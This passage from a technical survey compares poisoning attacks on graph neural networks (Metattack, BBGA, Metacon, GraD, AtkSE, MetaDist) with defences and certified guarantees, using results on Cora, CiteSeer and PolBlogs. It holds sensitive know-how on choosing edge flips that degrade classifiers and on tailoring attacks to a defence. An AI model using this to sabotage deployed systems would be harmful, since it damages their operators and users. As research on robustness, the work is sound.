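The meta-gradient has a direct term, which holds the model's weights fixed, and a training term, which follows a flip's effect on those weights. With plain gradient descent, the training term for a pair of nodes (u, v) is

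$$-\alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{d}{d a_{uv}} \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big).$$

The attack loss L may count errors on unlabelled nodes, but $L_{\text{train}}$ covers only the labelled ones. A flip can therefore have a large training term only if it changes what the surrogate computes for labelled nodes. Because the surrogate averages only twice, the training term is zero if both ends of the flip are more than two steps from every labelled node.

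Flips near labelled nodes also differ in strength. The surrogate averages features twice, so each node collects features along two-step routes, where each step either crosses an edge or stays at the same node. Suppose an attacker links a labelled node to a node v with four neighbours. This creates six new routes that bring features to the labelled node, two from v and one from each of v's neighbours. If the attacker instead links v to a neighbour of the labelled node, this creates only one.

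Yoon and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient on CiteSeer. The direct effect on the surrogate's predictions was about the same size for all three kinds of pair, but the training gradients were much larger for pairs that included a labelled node. This comparison leaves out the factor $\partial L / \partial \theta_T$, which can change how the pairs rank, so removing the training term is a better test.

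### Freezing the weights

For that test, Yoon and colleagues trained the surrogate once and kept its weights fixed. More of the edge flips were between unlabelled nodes, but the attack did much less damage.

Li and colleagues ran a fuller set of tests on Cora with a 10% budget, comparing the full meta-gradient with two versions that lack the training term. One version retrains the surrogate after every flip but treats its weights as constants when taking the gradient. The other trains the surrogate only once, on the clean graph. The GCN's accuracy without an attack was 83.6%.

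| Attack loss covers | Treatment of weights | Two labelled | One of each | Two unlabelled | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled nodes | Full meta-gradient | 60 | 442 | 3 | 71.6% |
| Unlabelled nodes | Retrained, held constant | 0 | 73 | 433 | 81.7% |
| Unlabelled nodes | Trained once | 0 | 77 | 429 | 82.8% |
| Labelled nodes | Full meta-gradient | 73 | 432 | 1 | 73.4% |
| Labelled nodes | Retrained, held constant | 74 | 431 | 1 | 79.9% |
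| Labelled nodes | Trained once | 76 | 422 | 8 | 79.6% |

When the loss was computed on unlabelled nodes, removing the training term moved most of the edge flips away from the labelled nodes and eliminated nearly all the damage. This is strong evidence that the training term causes Meta-Self's flips to gather around labelled nodes.

When the loss was computed on labelled nodes, holding the weights constant barely changed how the flips were spread across the three groups, because the direct term also depends on labelled nodes. But it made the attack much weaker, leaving the GCN with 79.9% accuracy, compared with 73.4% under the full meta-gradient. Being near labelled nodes is therefore not enough to make a flip harmful. The training term also helps determine which of the flips there are selected.

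### Changing the number of labels

If Metattack's changes gather around labelled nodes because the training set is small, a larger set should weaken the effect. Yoon and colleagues found this on CiteSeer, where the share of flips between unlabelled nodes generally rose as they labelled more of the graph. In their explanation, more flips can then affect the training loss, so the training term no longer singles out a few places and the direct term has more influence on which flips are chosen.

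Li and colleagues measured the same change on Cora by dividing each group's share of the flips by its share of the original edges. A value of 1 means the group received flips in proportion to its edges. For pairs of unlabelled nodes, the value was 0.007 with 10% of the nodes labelled, 0.90 with 50% and 8.9 with 90%. Metattack thus concentrated its flips on whichever set of nodes, labelled or unlabelled, was smaller.

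This switch needs both the training term and a loss on the unlabelled nodes. With 80% of Cora labelled, Meta-Train still made no flips between unlabelled nodes, and the GCN kept 88.4% accuracy, close to its 88.9% on the clean graph. Meta-Self lowered accuracy to 80.3%.

A victim model with few labels is also easier to poison. In another test, Li and colleagues labelled only 20 papers per class, as Kipf and Welling had done, and gave Metattack a 5% budget. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 63.8% on Cora and from 69.7% to 52.0% on CiteSeer. With 10% of the nodes labelled, it fell less, from 83.6% to 76.4% on Cora and from 74.6% to 71.1% on CiteSeer. Labelling 20 papers per class on Cora gives 140 labelled nodes, so the attack could flip nearly two edges for each one.

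### A shift between training and test nodes

Li and colleagues explain the damage as a distribution shift, in which the data a model learns from differ from the data it later classifies. They describe each node by the average of its own and its neighbours' features. They assume that, on a clean graph, these averages follow the same distribution for labelled and unlabelled nodes of a class. Flipping edges around the labelled nodes changes the averages the model learns from but leaves most of the others unchanged.

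They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over the classes. They then prove that adding a given number of edges between labelled nodes of different classes, spread evenly, causes a larger shift when the labelled set is smaller. The proof assumes two classes, normally distributed features and a homophilous graph in which every node has k neighbours. If the new edges equal a share δ of the original ones and a share t of the nodes is labelled, each labelled node gains δk/t neighbours from the other class.

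A small calculation shows how this can mislead a model. Suppose every node has four neighbours, three from its own class and one from the other. If nodes of its own class score 1 and the others score −1, the average over a node and its neighbours is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. If 10% of the nodes are labelled and the budget is 10%, each labelled node gains four neighbours from the other class, and its average falls to (4 − 5)/9 ≈ −0.11. A model trained on these nodes learns to associate the class with negative averages. It then misclassifies the unlabelled nodes, whose averages are still 0.6.

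If the attacker had spread the same edges over the whole graph, each node would have gained only 0.4 neighbours on average. The average would have fallen to about 0.48 for both labelled and unlabelled nodes, and the model would still have learned the right rule. DICE spreads its flips this way, which helps explain why it does so little harm.

The theorem proves only that the shift grows, and a shift does not always lower accuracy. With a budget of 5%, the labelled nodes' average in this example would be about 0.14, far below 0.6 but positive, so the model could still classify the unlabelled nodes correctly.

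Several experiments in *Dealing with the unevenness* (Zhan and Pei, 2022) support this explanation. After Metattack had changed 25% of Cora's edges, an average of 42% of a labelled node's neighbours shared its class, compared with 70% for other nodes. The paper also tested Metattack with some flips forbidden. Banning flips between unlabelled nodes made almost no difference. Allowing only those flips made Metattack hardly better than DICE, which makes random flips between classes. At a 5% budget on Cora, a GCN's accuracy was 81.0% under this restricted attack, 81.3% under DICE and 76.0% under ordinary Metattack.

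Li and colleagues separated the two effects of an edge between a labelled and an unlabelled node by letting Metattack's edges of this kind pass features in only one direction. The attack became stronger than the original when only the labelled nodes received features through these edges, and much weaker when only the unlabelled nodes did.

They also built a simple attack that needs no gradients. It chooses nodes with few neighbours. When there are fewer labelled nodes than unlabelled ones, it adds edges between nodes of different classes, with at least one labelled node in each pair, and uses pseudo-labels where necessary. On CiteSeer, it did about as much damage as Metattack and, at a 5% budget, took 0.06 seconds instead of 129. It also ran on a citation graph of 169,343 papers, for which Metattack needed too much memory.

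### Training the victim on other labelled nodes

If Metattack works by distorting the neighbourhoods of particular labelled nodes, it should do less damage when the victim model is trained on different ones. Zhan and Pei tested this on Cora. They set aside 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% for validation, which means checking a model while choosing its settings. They ran Metattack using the training nodes, then swapped the two sets and trained a GCN on the validation nodes.

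| Edges changed | Trained on the nodes Metattack used | Trained on the validation nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.8% | 81.8% |
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| 15% | 63.6% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 80.5% |
| 25% | 52.2% | 79.3% |

The graph and the number of labels were the same in both columns, so most of the damage depended on which nodes the victim was trained on. Zhan and Pei conclude that such attacks lack robustness, since a poisoned graph is fitted to one choice of training nodes.

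Li and colleagues ran Metattack with one random choice of labelled nodes and trained the victim model with another. On Cora and CiteSeer, the attack did little more damage than random edge flips, even though the attacker had as many correct labels as before.

By contrast, giving Metattack the true classes of the unlabelled nodes made little difference in their tests. At a 5% budget, a GCN's accuracy on Cora was 75.8% when the attack used true classes and 76.4% when it used pseudo-labels. On CiteSeer, the figures were 71.2% and 71.1%. Knowing which nodes the victim will learn from therefore helps an attacker much more than knowing the other nodes' true classes.

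A defender can exploit the concentration of changes around labelled nodes, but only with labels that the attacker did not plan for. An attacker who suspects that the defender will also train on the validation nodes can include them, but must then spread the budget over more nodes.

Li and colleagues proposed a defence called STRG that needs no spare labels. It first trains a classifier on node features alone, which the attack has not changed. It then takes the classifier's 80 most confident predictions for each class as pseudo-labels and trains a GCN on those nodes. With 20% of the edges changed, STRG reached 77.7% accuracy on Cora and 76.1% on CiteSeer, compared with 60.3% and 56.3% for an ordinary GCN. STRG could not work on PolBlogs, which lacks the informative features it depends on.

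Knowing where Metattack flips edges also improves existing defences. GCN-Jaccard, for example, removes edges between nodes that share few features, including some genuine edges. When Li and colleagues restricted it to edges around the labelled nodes, its accuracy on Cora at a 10% budget rose from 74.7% to 77.5%. Gosch and colleagues use pseudo-labels to guarantee that predictions withstand a limited amount of poisoning. They divide the graph into parts and add pseudo-labels and artificial edges to each, because the parts would otherwise contain too few labels and edges.

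### Why the attack can still work on DeepWalk

Metattack's success against DeepWalk on PolBlogs seems to contradict this account, since DeepWalk computes its embeddings without labels. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self also raised the error rate from 20.3% to 28.1% for a classifier trained on DeepWalk embeddings.

But that classifier did use labels. Zügner and Günnemann trained every victim model with the same labelled nodes they had used to create the attack. New edges at those nodes can shift their embeddings, which the classifier then uses to learn where each class lies.

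These results show that the flips can transfer to a different kind of model, but not that they transfer to a different set of training nodes, so the attack may still be fitted to one set of labelled nodes. A direct test would keep the poisoned embeddings and train the classifier on other labelled nodes, but Zügner and Günnemann did not run one.

Sharing the labelled nodes is not enough either, since Meta-Self failed against DeepWalk on CiteSeer under the same conditions. Some of Metattack's damage does not depend on the victim's labels, because it also harmed link prediction in the CLGA experiments.

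### Spreading the flips: BBGA and Metacon

Zhan and Pei responded with the Black-Box Gradient Attack (BBGA), which requires no labels and no knowledge of which nodes are used for training. It clusters the nodes by their edges and features and uses the clusters as pseudo-labels. It then divides the nodes into five parts. For each part, it trains a surrogate on that part alone and calculates meta-gradients for the loss on the other four. BBGA adds up the five resulting scores for each pair of nodes and discards pairs whose scores vary too much, which removes flips that are useful against only one training set. It also does not link nodes that have very few features in common.

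About 80% of BBGA's flips on Cora fell between nodes outside the training set, roughly the share expected by chance. Zhan and Pei tested it with a new random choice of training nodes each time. With a 20% budget, it raised a GCN's error rate on Cora to 23.9%, compared with 22.6% for a version of Metattack that used the same clusters and 21.3% for random additions. BBGA did best in all their tests against an ordinary GCN, but those tests used budgets of 20% to 80%. When Yoon and colleagues tested it with a 5% budget, it lowered accuracy on Cora only from 83.6% to 82.7%.

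Metacon, the attack that Yoon and colleagues propose, keeps Metattack's labels but reduces its focus on labelled nodes. They argue that Metattack misses harmful flips elsewhere because its surrogate learns from so few nodes. Metacon therefore trains the surrogate with an additional loss that needs no labels:

$$L_{\text{sur}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{con}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, $L_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive loss, and λ sets its weight. Since unlabelled nodes now affect training, flips near them can have a large training term. Metacon still chooses flips by the meta-gradient of the cross-entropy, as Metattack does.

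One of the two versions, Metacon-S, uses a loss much like CLGA's, but it compares the surrogate's class probabilities instead of embeddings, and takes them from the original graph and a single altered copy. The loss covers only the unlabelled nodes because including the labelled ones brought no benefit. Under simplifying assumptions, including balanced classes and a surrogate without nonlinear steps, Yoon and colleagues prove that this loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy. Reducing it should therefore push the surrogate in roughly the same direction as training on real labels.

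Comparing every node with every other is expensive, so Metacon-D uses a loss that avoids these comparisons and covers all nodes:

$$L_{\text{con}} = m(P, P') + \mu_1\big(v(P) + v(P')\big) + \mu_2\big(c(P) + c(P')\big).$$

P and P′ hold the class probabilities for the original graph and the altered copy. The term m is the average squared distance between a node's two sets of probabilities, so reducing it brings the two sets closer. The term v penalises classes whose probability varies too little from node to node, which stops the surrogate from making the same prediction for every node. The term c penalises correlations between classes, and μ₁ and μ₂ are weights. On Cora, Metacon-D needed 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 5.5 GB for Metattack and 22.4 GB for Metacon-S.

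The table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent after each attack had changed 5% of the edges.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 85.3 |
| CLGA | 81.2 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 84.8 |
| Metattack | 76.9 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Metacon-S | 75.4 | 64.1 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| Metacon-D | 75.3 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 75.7 |

Both versions of Metacon did more damage than Metattack on every graph, but by at most two percentage points, and results varied by about a point between runs on most graphs. Yoon and colleagues also searched for good values of λ and the share of edges to drop, but ran the other attacks with their published settings, which may have favoured Metacon. Against two other graph neural networks, GraphSAGE and GAT, Metacon was stronger than Metattack on Cora and CiteSeer but slightly weaker on PolBlogs. Yoon and colleagues counted where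 the flips fell only for Metacon-S, which made more of them between unlabelled nodes than Metattack did on both Cora and CiteSeer.

Involving the unlabelled nodes does not guarantee a stronger attack. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with one that trains the surrogate to predict edges, the attack on CiteSeer was weaker than plain Metattack, with accuracy at 70.2%. They attribute this to a mismatch between predicting edges and classifying nodes. On PolBlogs, however, the same change made the attack slightly stronger, lowering accuracy from 76.6% to 75.8%.

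Metacon still needs real labels to train its surrogate and to produce the pseudo-labels in its attack loss. It spreads its edge flips more widely, which might make it less dependent on a particular set of training nodes, but Yoon and colleagues did not test it against a victim model trained on a different set.

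## Better substitutes for missing labels, and tests on other models, 2022 to 2026

Metacon changes what the surrogate learns from, while other recent attacks change the loss that the attacker tries to raise on the unlabelled nodes. This loss determines how strongly each pseudo-label influences which edge is flipped next, and with a better one the attacker can do more damage using the same labels, features and budget.

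### How cross-entropy wastes the budget

Meta-Self raises the cross-entropy on its pseudo-labels. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* that this loss directs too many flips at nodes the surrogate already misclassifies. In their two-class example, removing the edge between two nodes lowers the probability of one node's assigned class from 0.7 to 0.2 and that of the other to 0.6. The first node is now misclassified, so the attacker should turn to the second. But cross-entropy has a larger gradient at the first node, so the attack will probably keep targeting the first.

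Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, put numbers on this. A flip affects a node's loss through the scores that the surrogate computes for each class before the softmax. They add up the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to these scores. Let q be the probability of the node's assigned class. For cross-entropy, −log q, the slope is q − 1 for the assigned class and equals the class's own probability for every other class. The other probabilities add up to 1 − q, so the total is

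$$(1-q) + (1-q) = 2(1-q).$$

Liu and colleagues propose GraD (short for gradient debias), an attack that lowers q itself instead of log q. This multiplies every slope by q, so the total becomes 2q(1 − q).

| Probability of the assigned class, q | Cross-entropy, 2(1 − q) | GraD, 2q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

Under cross-entropy, a node that is almost certainly misclassified has nearly twice the influence of one that is about equally likely to be classified correctly or incorrectly. GraD reverses this order, giving the uncertain node more than five times the influence of the misclassified one. The full gradient also depends on how much an edge flip changes the node's scores, but that factor is the same for both losses.

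Because each pseudo-label is the surrogate's top class, few nodes start with a low q. Successful flips create more low-q nodes, so cross-entropy wastes more of the budget as the attack goes on. When Liu and colleagues trained a GCN on the attacked graphs, they found more nodes at both extremes, either safely classified or badly misclassified, after Meta-Self than after GraD.

GraD otherwise works much like Meta-Self, with the same kind of surrogate and pseudo-labels, and takes about as long to run. Liu and colleagues say it requires node attributes, training labels and the graph structure, but they also ran it on PolBlogs, which has no attributes.

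The idea of not rewarding further damage to misclassified nodes is older than GraD. In 2019, Xu and colleagues used PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and a margin loss that stops rewarding the attacker once a node is misclassified by a set margin. Peng and Xu tested both with a 5% budget. With cross-entropy, PGD left a GCN with 83.7% accuracy on Cora, slightly above its 82.8% on the clean graph. With the margin loss, accuracy fell to 80.5%. On PolBlogs, accuracy was 95.2% on the clean graph, 93.2% with cross-entropy and 85.7% with the margin loss.

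### More accurate gradients: AtkSE

The same group had earlier tried to improve Meta-Self without changing its loss. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) introduced AtkSE (Attacking by Shrinking Errors), which corrects three kinds of error in the gradients.

For each of the 64 most promising node pairs, AtkSE sets the edge's strength to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn and averages the five gradients, to estimate the effect of a whole flip better than a single gradient can. In the earlier example of papers v and w, the average predicts a fall of 1.24 in v's output, closer to the actual 1.33 than the single gradient's 1.86.

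The gradients also depend on the surrogate's random starting weights. When Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph, the less harmful of two edges sometimes had the larger gradient. AtkSE smooths this variation by adding 0.8 times the previous round's accumulated gradients to each new round's gradients. Tiny changes to the node features can also change the gradients sharply, so AtkSE averages the gradients over five copies of X with a little random noise added.

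The two papers report identical results for Meta-Self, which makes AtkSE and GraD easy to compare. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent with 5% of the edges changed.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 84.0 |
| Meta-Self | 75.8 | 60.4 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| AtkSE | 73.7 | 59.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| GraD | 71.4 | 55.8 | 69.5 | 75.0 |

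On three of the four graphs, GraD's change to the loss lowered accuracy more than AtkSE's three gradient corrections together. Removing any one of those corrections weakened AtkSE by at most 1.5 percentage points against a GCN. With only 3% of Cora's edges changed, GraD lowered accuracy to 75.2%, slightly lower than Meta-Self did with 5%.

### Soft labels from a changing teacher: MetaDist

GraD still treats each pseudo-label as certain, so a node that the surrogate assigns to a class with probability 0.55 gets the same kind of label as one assigned with probability 0.99. Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, keeps the probabilities for all classes as a soft pseudo-label.

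MetaDist uses two surrogates, both GCNs. The teacher is first trained on the clean graph and supplies the soft labels. The student trains from the labelled nodes on the current, partly changed graph. The attack looks for flips that make the student disagree with the teacher. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class c, the disagreement at one node is

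$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

and the attack loss is its average over the unlabelled nodes. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ordinary version, which is more common in training one model to imitate another, exchanges p and q.

The order matters. For the ordinary divergence, the slopes add up to the sum of |q_c − p_c| over the classes, which is largest when the student confidently disagrees with the teacher. It therefore wastes the budget much as cross-entropy does. For the reverse divergence, the sum is

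$$\sum_c q_c \left| \log \frac{q_c}{p_c} - D(Q \,\|\, P) \right|.$$

With only two classes, this simplifies to

$$2q(1-q)\,\left| \log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p} \right|,$$

where p and q are the probabilities of the teacher's preferred class. This is GraD's expression multiplied by the gap between the two models' log-odds. Suppose the teacher gives its preferred class a probability of 0.95.

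| Student's probability, q | Ordinary divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.56 |

Peng and Xu found that, for undecided nodes on Cora, the slopes of the reverse divergence were more than ten times as large as GraD's. They argue that this stronger signal makes the best flip easier to select. But size alone cannot explain the advantage, because multiplying every gradient by ten would not change the ranking of the flips.

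The shape of the curve is a better explanation. In the two-class example, a node has the most influence when q is about 0.36, after the student has switched to the wrong class. GraD's curve peaks at 0.5, just as the prediction changes. MetaDist should therefore push nodes further past the boundary, and the results fit this. Most nodes misclassified after GraD had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.7, while many of those misclassified after MetaDist had a confidence close to 1. High-confidence errors should be harder to reverse when the victim differs from the surrogate.

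The other new element is that the teacher changes during the attack, while Meta-Self's pseudo-labels stay the same. Fully retraining the teacher on the changed graph would not help, because it would end up the same as the student and leave nothing to disagree about. MetaDist instead moves the teacher by a single step, using the gradient from the end of the student's training:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{teacher}} - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_{\text{student}}}(A', X),\, y_L\big).$$

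Here η is the teacher's learning rate. Each round of the attack then has four steps:

1. Train the student on the current graph and the known labels.
2. Move the teacher by one step.
3. Let both models classify the unlabelled nodes of the current graph, and compute the meta-gradient of their disagreement.
4. Make the flip that this gradient favours most.

Both surrogates are trained on real labels and take the node features X as input, so MetaDist improves the substitute for the missing labels without reducing the need for the known ones.

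Peng and Xu also removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributes. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent at a 5% budget.

| Version | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |
| Ordinary divergence | 75.0 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Fixed soft labels from the clean graph | 68.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| Fixed teacher, new predictions each round | 69.8 | 59.0 | 71.2 | 76.1 |

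The direction of the divergence matters most. With the ordinary divergence, MetaDist does only slightly more damage than Meta-Self, even though it still has soft labels and a changing teacher, so soft labels alone achieve little. The reverse divergence requires soft labels, however, because a hard label gives the other classes a probability of zero, which would make the divergence infinite.

Updating the teacher adds 1 to 4 percentage points over fixed soft labels. On Cora, using an unchanged teacher to classify the altered graph was worse than keeping its original predictions. Peng and Xu suggest that a model trained only on the clean graph becomes unreliable when the graph has changed too much.

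### How well the attacks carry over

Peng and Xu compared MetaDist with ten other attacks, using each one's official code and recommended settings. They tested the attacks on a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They trained every victim model ten times. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the GCN and then the GAT, in percent, with 5% of the edges changed.

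| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 / 84.4 | 72.1 / 73.3 | 95.2 / 95.4 | 85.6 / 85.6 |
| DICE | 82.4 / 83.3 | 71.6 / 72.3 | 89.0 / 90.6 | 84.5 / 84.1 |
| Meta-Self | 75.2 / 80.6 | 68.3 / 73.1 | 77.6 / 88.2 | 80.6 / 82.3 |
| AtkSE | 77.2 / 83.6 | 65.2 / 72.6 | 76.0 / 86.0 | 75.4 / 76.9 |
| GraD | 69.5 / 79.7 | 60.5 / 71.6 | 74.4 / 85.4 | 79.9 / 82.5 |
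| Metacon-D | 76.9 / 79.6 | 65.4 / 67.9 | 76.4 / 84.8 | 78.8 / 81.0 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 / 78.6 | 57.6 / 66.6 | 68.1 / 75.6 | 73.8 / 76.8 |

MetaDist did the most damage in all eight columns of results, though its lead over AtkSE against the GAT on Cora-ML was negligible. On Cora and PolBlogs, it also did more damage than Meta-Self, GraD and Metacon-D at budgets from 1% to 10%.

An attack's damage to a GCN is a poor predictor of its damage to other models. On CiteSeer, GraD lowered the GCN's accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points but the GAT's by less than two. Meta-Self lowered the GAT's accuracy only from 73.3% on the clean graph to 73.1%. Metacon-D was much weaker than GraD against the GCN but stronger against the GAT. Even MetaDist did less than half as much damage to the GAT as to the GCN.

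This weakness also depends on the experiment. In the GraD paper, Liu and colleagues report that Meta-Self lowered a GAT's accuracy on CiteSeer from 68.2% to 60.3%, about as much as GraD did. They used the full CiteSeer graph, including nodes without edges, which may explain part of the difference. The ranking of the attacks also varies between experiments. AtkSE beat Meta-Self on Cora in its authors' tests but not in Peng and Xu's.

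### Defended models

Peng and Xu also trained three defended models on the attacked graphs. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain features. ProGNN, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a cleaned-up adjacency matrix together with the model's weights. SimPGCN is designed to preserve the similarity between nodes' features. The table gives their accuracy in percent at a 5% budget, alongside an ordinary GCN's.

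| Graph and attack | GCN | RGCN | ProGNN | SimPGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 82.8 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| Cora, Meta-Self | 75.2 | 76.9 | 81.9 | 78.6 |
| Cora, GraD | 69.5 | 73.7 | 79.9 | 78.2 |
| Cora, MetaDist | 67.2 | 71.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| PolBlogs, none | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| PolBlogs, Meta-Self | 77.6 | 78.0 | 94.3 | 75.2 |
| PolBlogs, GraD | 74.4 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 73.9 |
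| PolBlogs, MetaDist | 68.1 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 67.9 |

On Cora, all three defences helped. On PolBlogs, SimPGCN did no better than the undefended GCN, as expected, because it relies on node features and PolBlogs has none. ProGNN seems by far the best defence on PolBlogs. It almost completely stopped Meta-Self, and MetaDist was the first attack in the comparison to lower ProGNN's accuracy by ten percentage points.

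However, all of these attacks selected edge flips to harm an undefended GCN. The results show how well the defences withstand flips selected against another model, but they give little evidence of how well the defences would withstand an attacker who knows the defence.

### Attacks fitted to a defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 49 published defences and sorted them by how they work. Before running any experiments, they selected seven that covered most of the categories, usually the most cited in each. These included RGCN, ProGNN and a version of GCN-Jaccard. They then designed separate attacks for each.

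Their attacker knows much more than Metattack's. It has the defended model, its trained parameters and all the data, and it measures errors against the nodes' true classes. The aim is to find out how much damage is possible, so the results do not show what an attacker without labels could achieve.

The experiments used two citation graphs, CiteSeer and one that the paper calls Cora ML. The latter's 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges match the graph that other papers call Cora. Each graph had five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training. The experiments covered poisoning and evasion, with attacks on the whole test set and on single nodes. The defences were tuned first, because many were fragile with their published settings.

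The poisoning attacks were Metattack and a new attack, Meta-PGD. Meta-PGD takes gradients through training, as Metattack does, but lets all edges vary continuously during the search, as PGD does. It can therefore revise its early choices, while Metattack has to build on each flip it has already made. Meta-PGD was often the stronger of the two. Most attacks on the whole test set used losses that compare the true class with the strongest wrong class. One of these losses, from a 2021 paper by Geisler and colleagues, prevented the attack from wasting its budget on misclassified nodes two years before GraD.

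Adapting an attack to a defence mostly means finding edge flips that get past it. Against GCN-Jaccard, the attacker only has to avoid adding edges between nodes with few features in common, and a first working attack took about half an hour to produce. For SVD-GCN, this took three days. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the strongest patterns, which removes most of the edges an ordinary attack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore weighted each possible edge by how much of it would survive the simplification. Adding edges to nodes with many neighbours was especially effective. Changing 2% of the edges lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

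To compare defences over a range of budgets, they plotted accuracy against the number of flips and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. A score of 0% means the defended model is no better than that network, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

These scores were 40% lower on average under fitted attacks than under attacks reused from an ordinary GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported.

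Mujkanovic and colleagues also tried each attacked graph on the other models. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model harmed it more than any attack designed for another model. Attacks designed for ProGNN worked unusually well on other models. The team published the attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but passing it does not prove that a defence is robust. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the test had left out the graphs designed against it.

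Researchers still evaluate defences with reused attacks. *KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the edges whose deletion most changes a measure of how hard the graph is to learn from. The measure uses pseudo-labels from clustering, so the defence needs no real labels. The experiments test it on graphs altered in advance by Metattack, min-max, DICE, Nettack or random changes.

ProGNN's 85.6% on PolBlogs under MetaDist is therefore best read as an upper limit on its robustness, because an attack that took ProGNN into account could lower the figure further.

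### Guarantees against any attack

Testing more attacks can only lower an estimate of robustness. A certificate instead proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction, whatever the attacker knows. In 2026, Gosch and colleagues published certificates that cover changes to training labels, edges or both.

Their method divides the edges among k groups and trains a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each edge to a group using only the features of its two nodes, which the certificate assumes are clean. The models then vote on each node's class. Adding or removing an edge affects one group, so it changes at most one vote. If 600 of 800 models vote for one class and 149 for the runner-up, any 225 flips leave the winner with at least 375 votes and the runner-up with at most 374, so the prediction cannot change. Each training label also goes to only one group, so changing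 a label changes at most one vote.

The number of groups limits how many changes the certificate can cover, because changing half the votes is always enough to overturn a result. The main experiments on Cora-ML used 80 groups for labels and 800 for edges, so the guarantee can cover at most 40 changed labels (about 5% of the 843 used for training) or 400 edge flips (about 5% of the graph's 7,981 edges). Most predictions have a narrower majority, so their guarantees cover fewer changes.

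More groups raise this limit but leave each model with less training data. With 80 groups, each model has only about ten labels for seven classes. Voting among GCNs trained on these alone was about 40% accurate on Cora-ML, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues restore most of the accuracy by adding pseudo-labels to each group. They first spread the known labels along the edges, then add a GCN's most confident predictions. For edge attacks, the artificial edges join nodes that probably belong to the same class. The resulting ensembles typically reach 70% to 80% accuracy on clean graphs.

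A network that uses only node features is immune to any change in the edges, and it reaches 74.0% accuracy on Cora-ML. A graph neural network's certificate against edge flips is therefore useful only where its guaranteed accuracy is higher than that, which leaves little room for improvement. On CiteSeer, the features-only network was even more accurate than a single GCN, at 70.4% compared with 67.5%.

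Protecting labels and edges together is harder still. The smaller graphs allowed only about ten groups, and a single change left almost no guaranteed accuracy. PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, allowed 200 groups, which limits the guarantee to 100 changes, labels and edges combined. The method also depends on homophily. On artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well once that share passed 70%.

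These ensembles may be much more robust than the guarantee shows. When Gosch and colleagues used Meta-PGD to attack a single GCN and then trained the ensemble on the changed graph, the ensemble's accuracy hardly fell. But this attack was again reused from another model. An attack fitted to the ensemble would have to calculate gradients through the division into groups and the training of hundreds of models, and the authors know of no established way to do that.

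## What node features contribute, and attacks that use only edges

Several of the defences above depend on node features, but the role of features in the attack is less clear. An attack may require a feature matrix as input even if the matrix contains no information, and informative features may still help it find more harmful edge flips.

### Running the attacks on a graph without features

PolBlogs separates these two possibilities because its blogs have no attributes. Metattack's surrogate, softmax(Â²XW), needs a matrix X, but Zügner and Günnemann list no features for PolBlogs and do not specify in their description of the experiments what they used instead. If X is the identity matrix, the usual substitute, the surrogate learns a separate row of weights for each blog. A blog's prediction is then a weighted sum of the rows of all blogs within two steps. Training on a labelled blog adjusts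 those rows, which also changes the predictions for unlabelled blogs that share some of the same neighbours. The surrogate can therefore learn from edges and labels alone.

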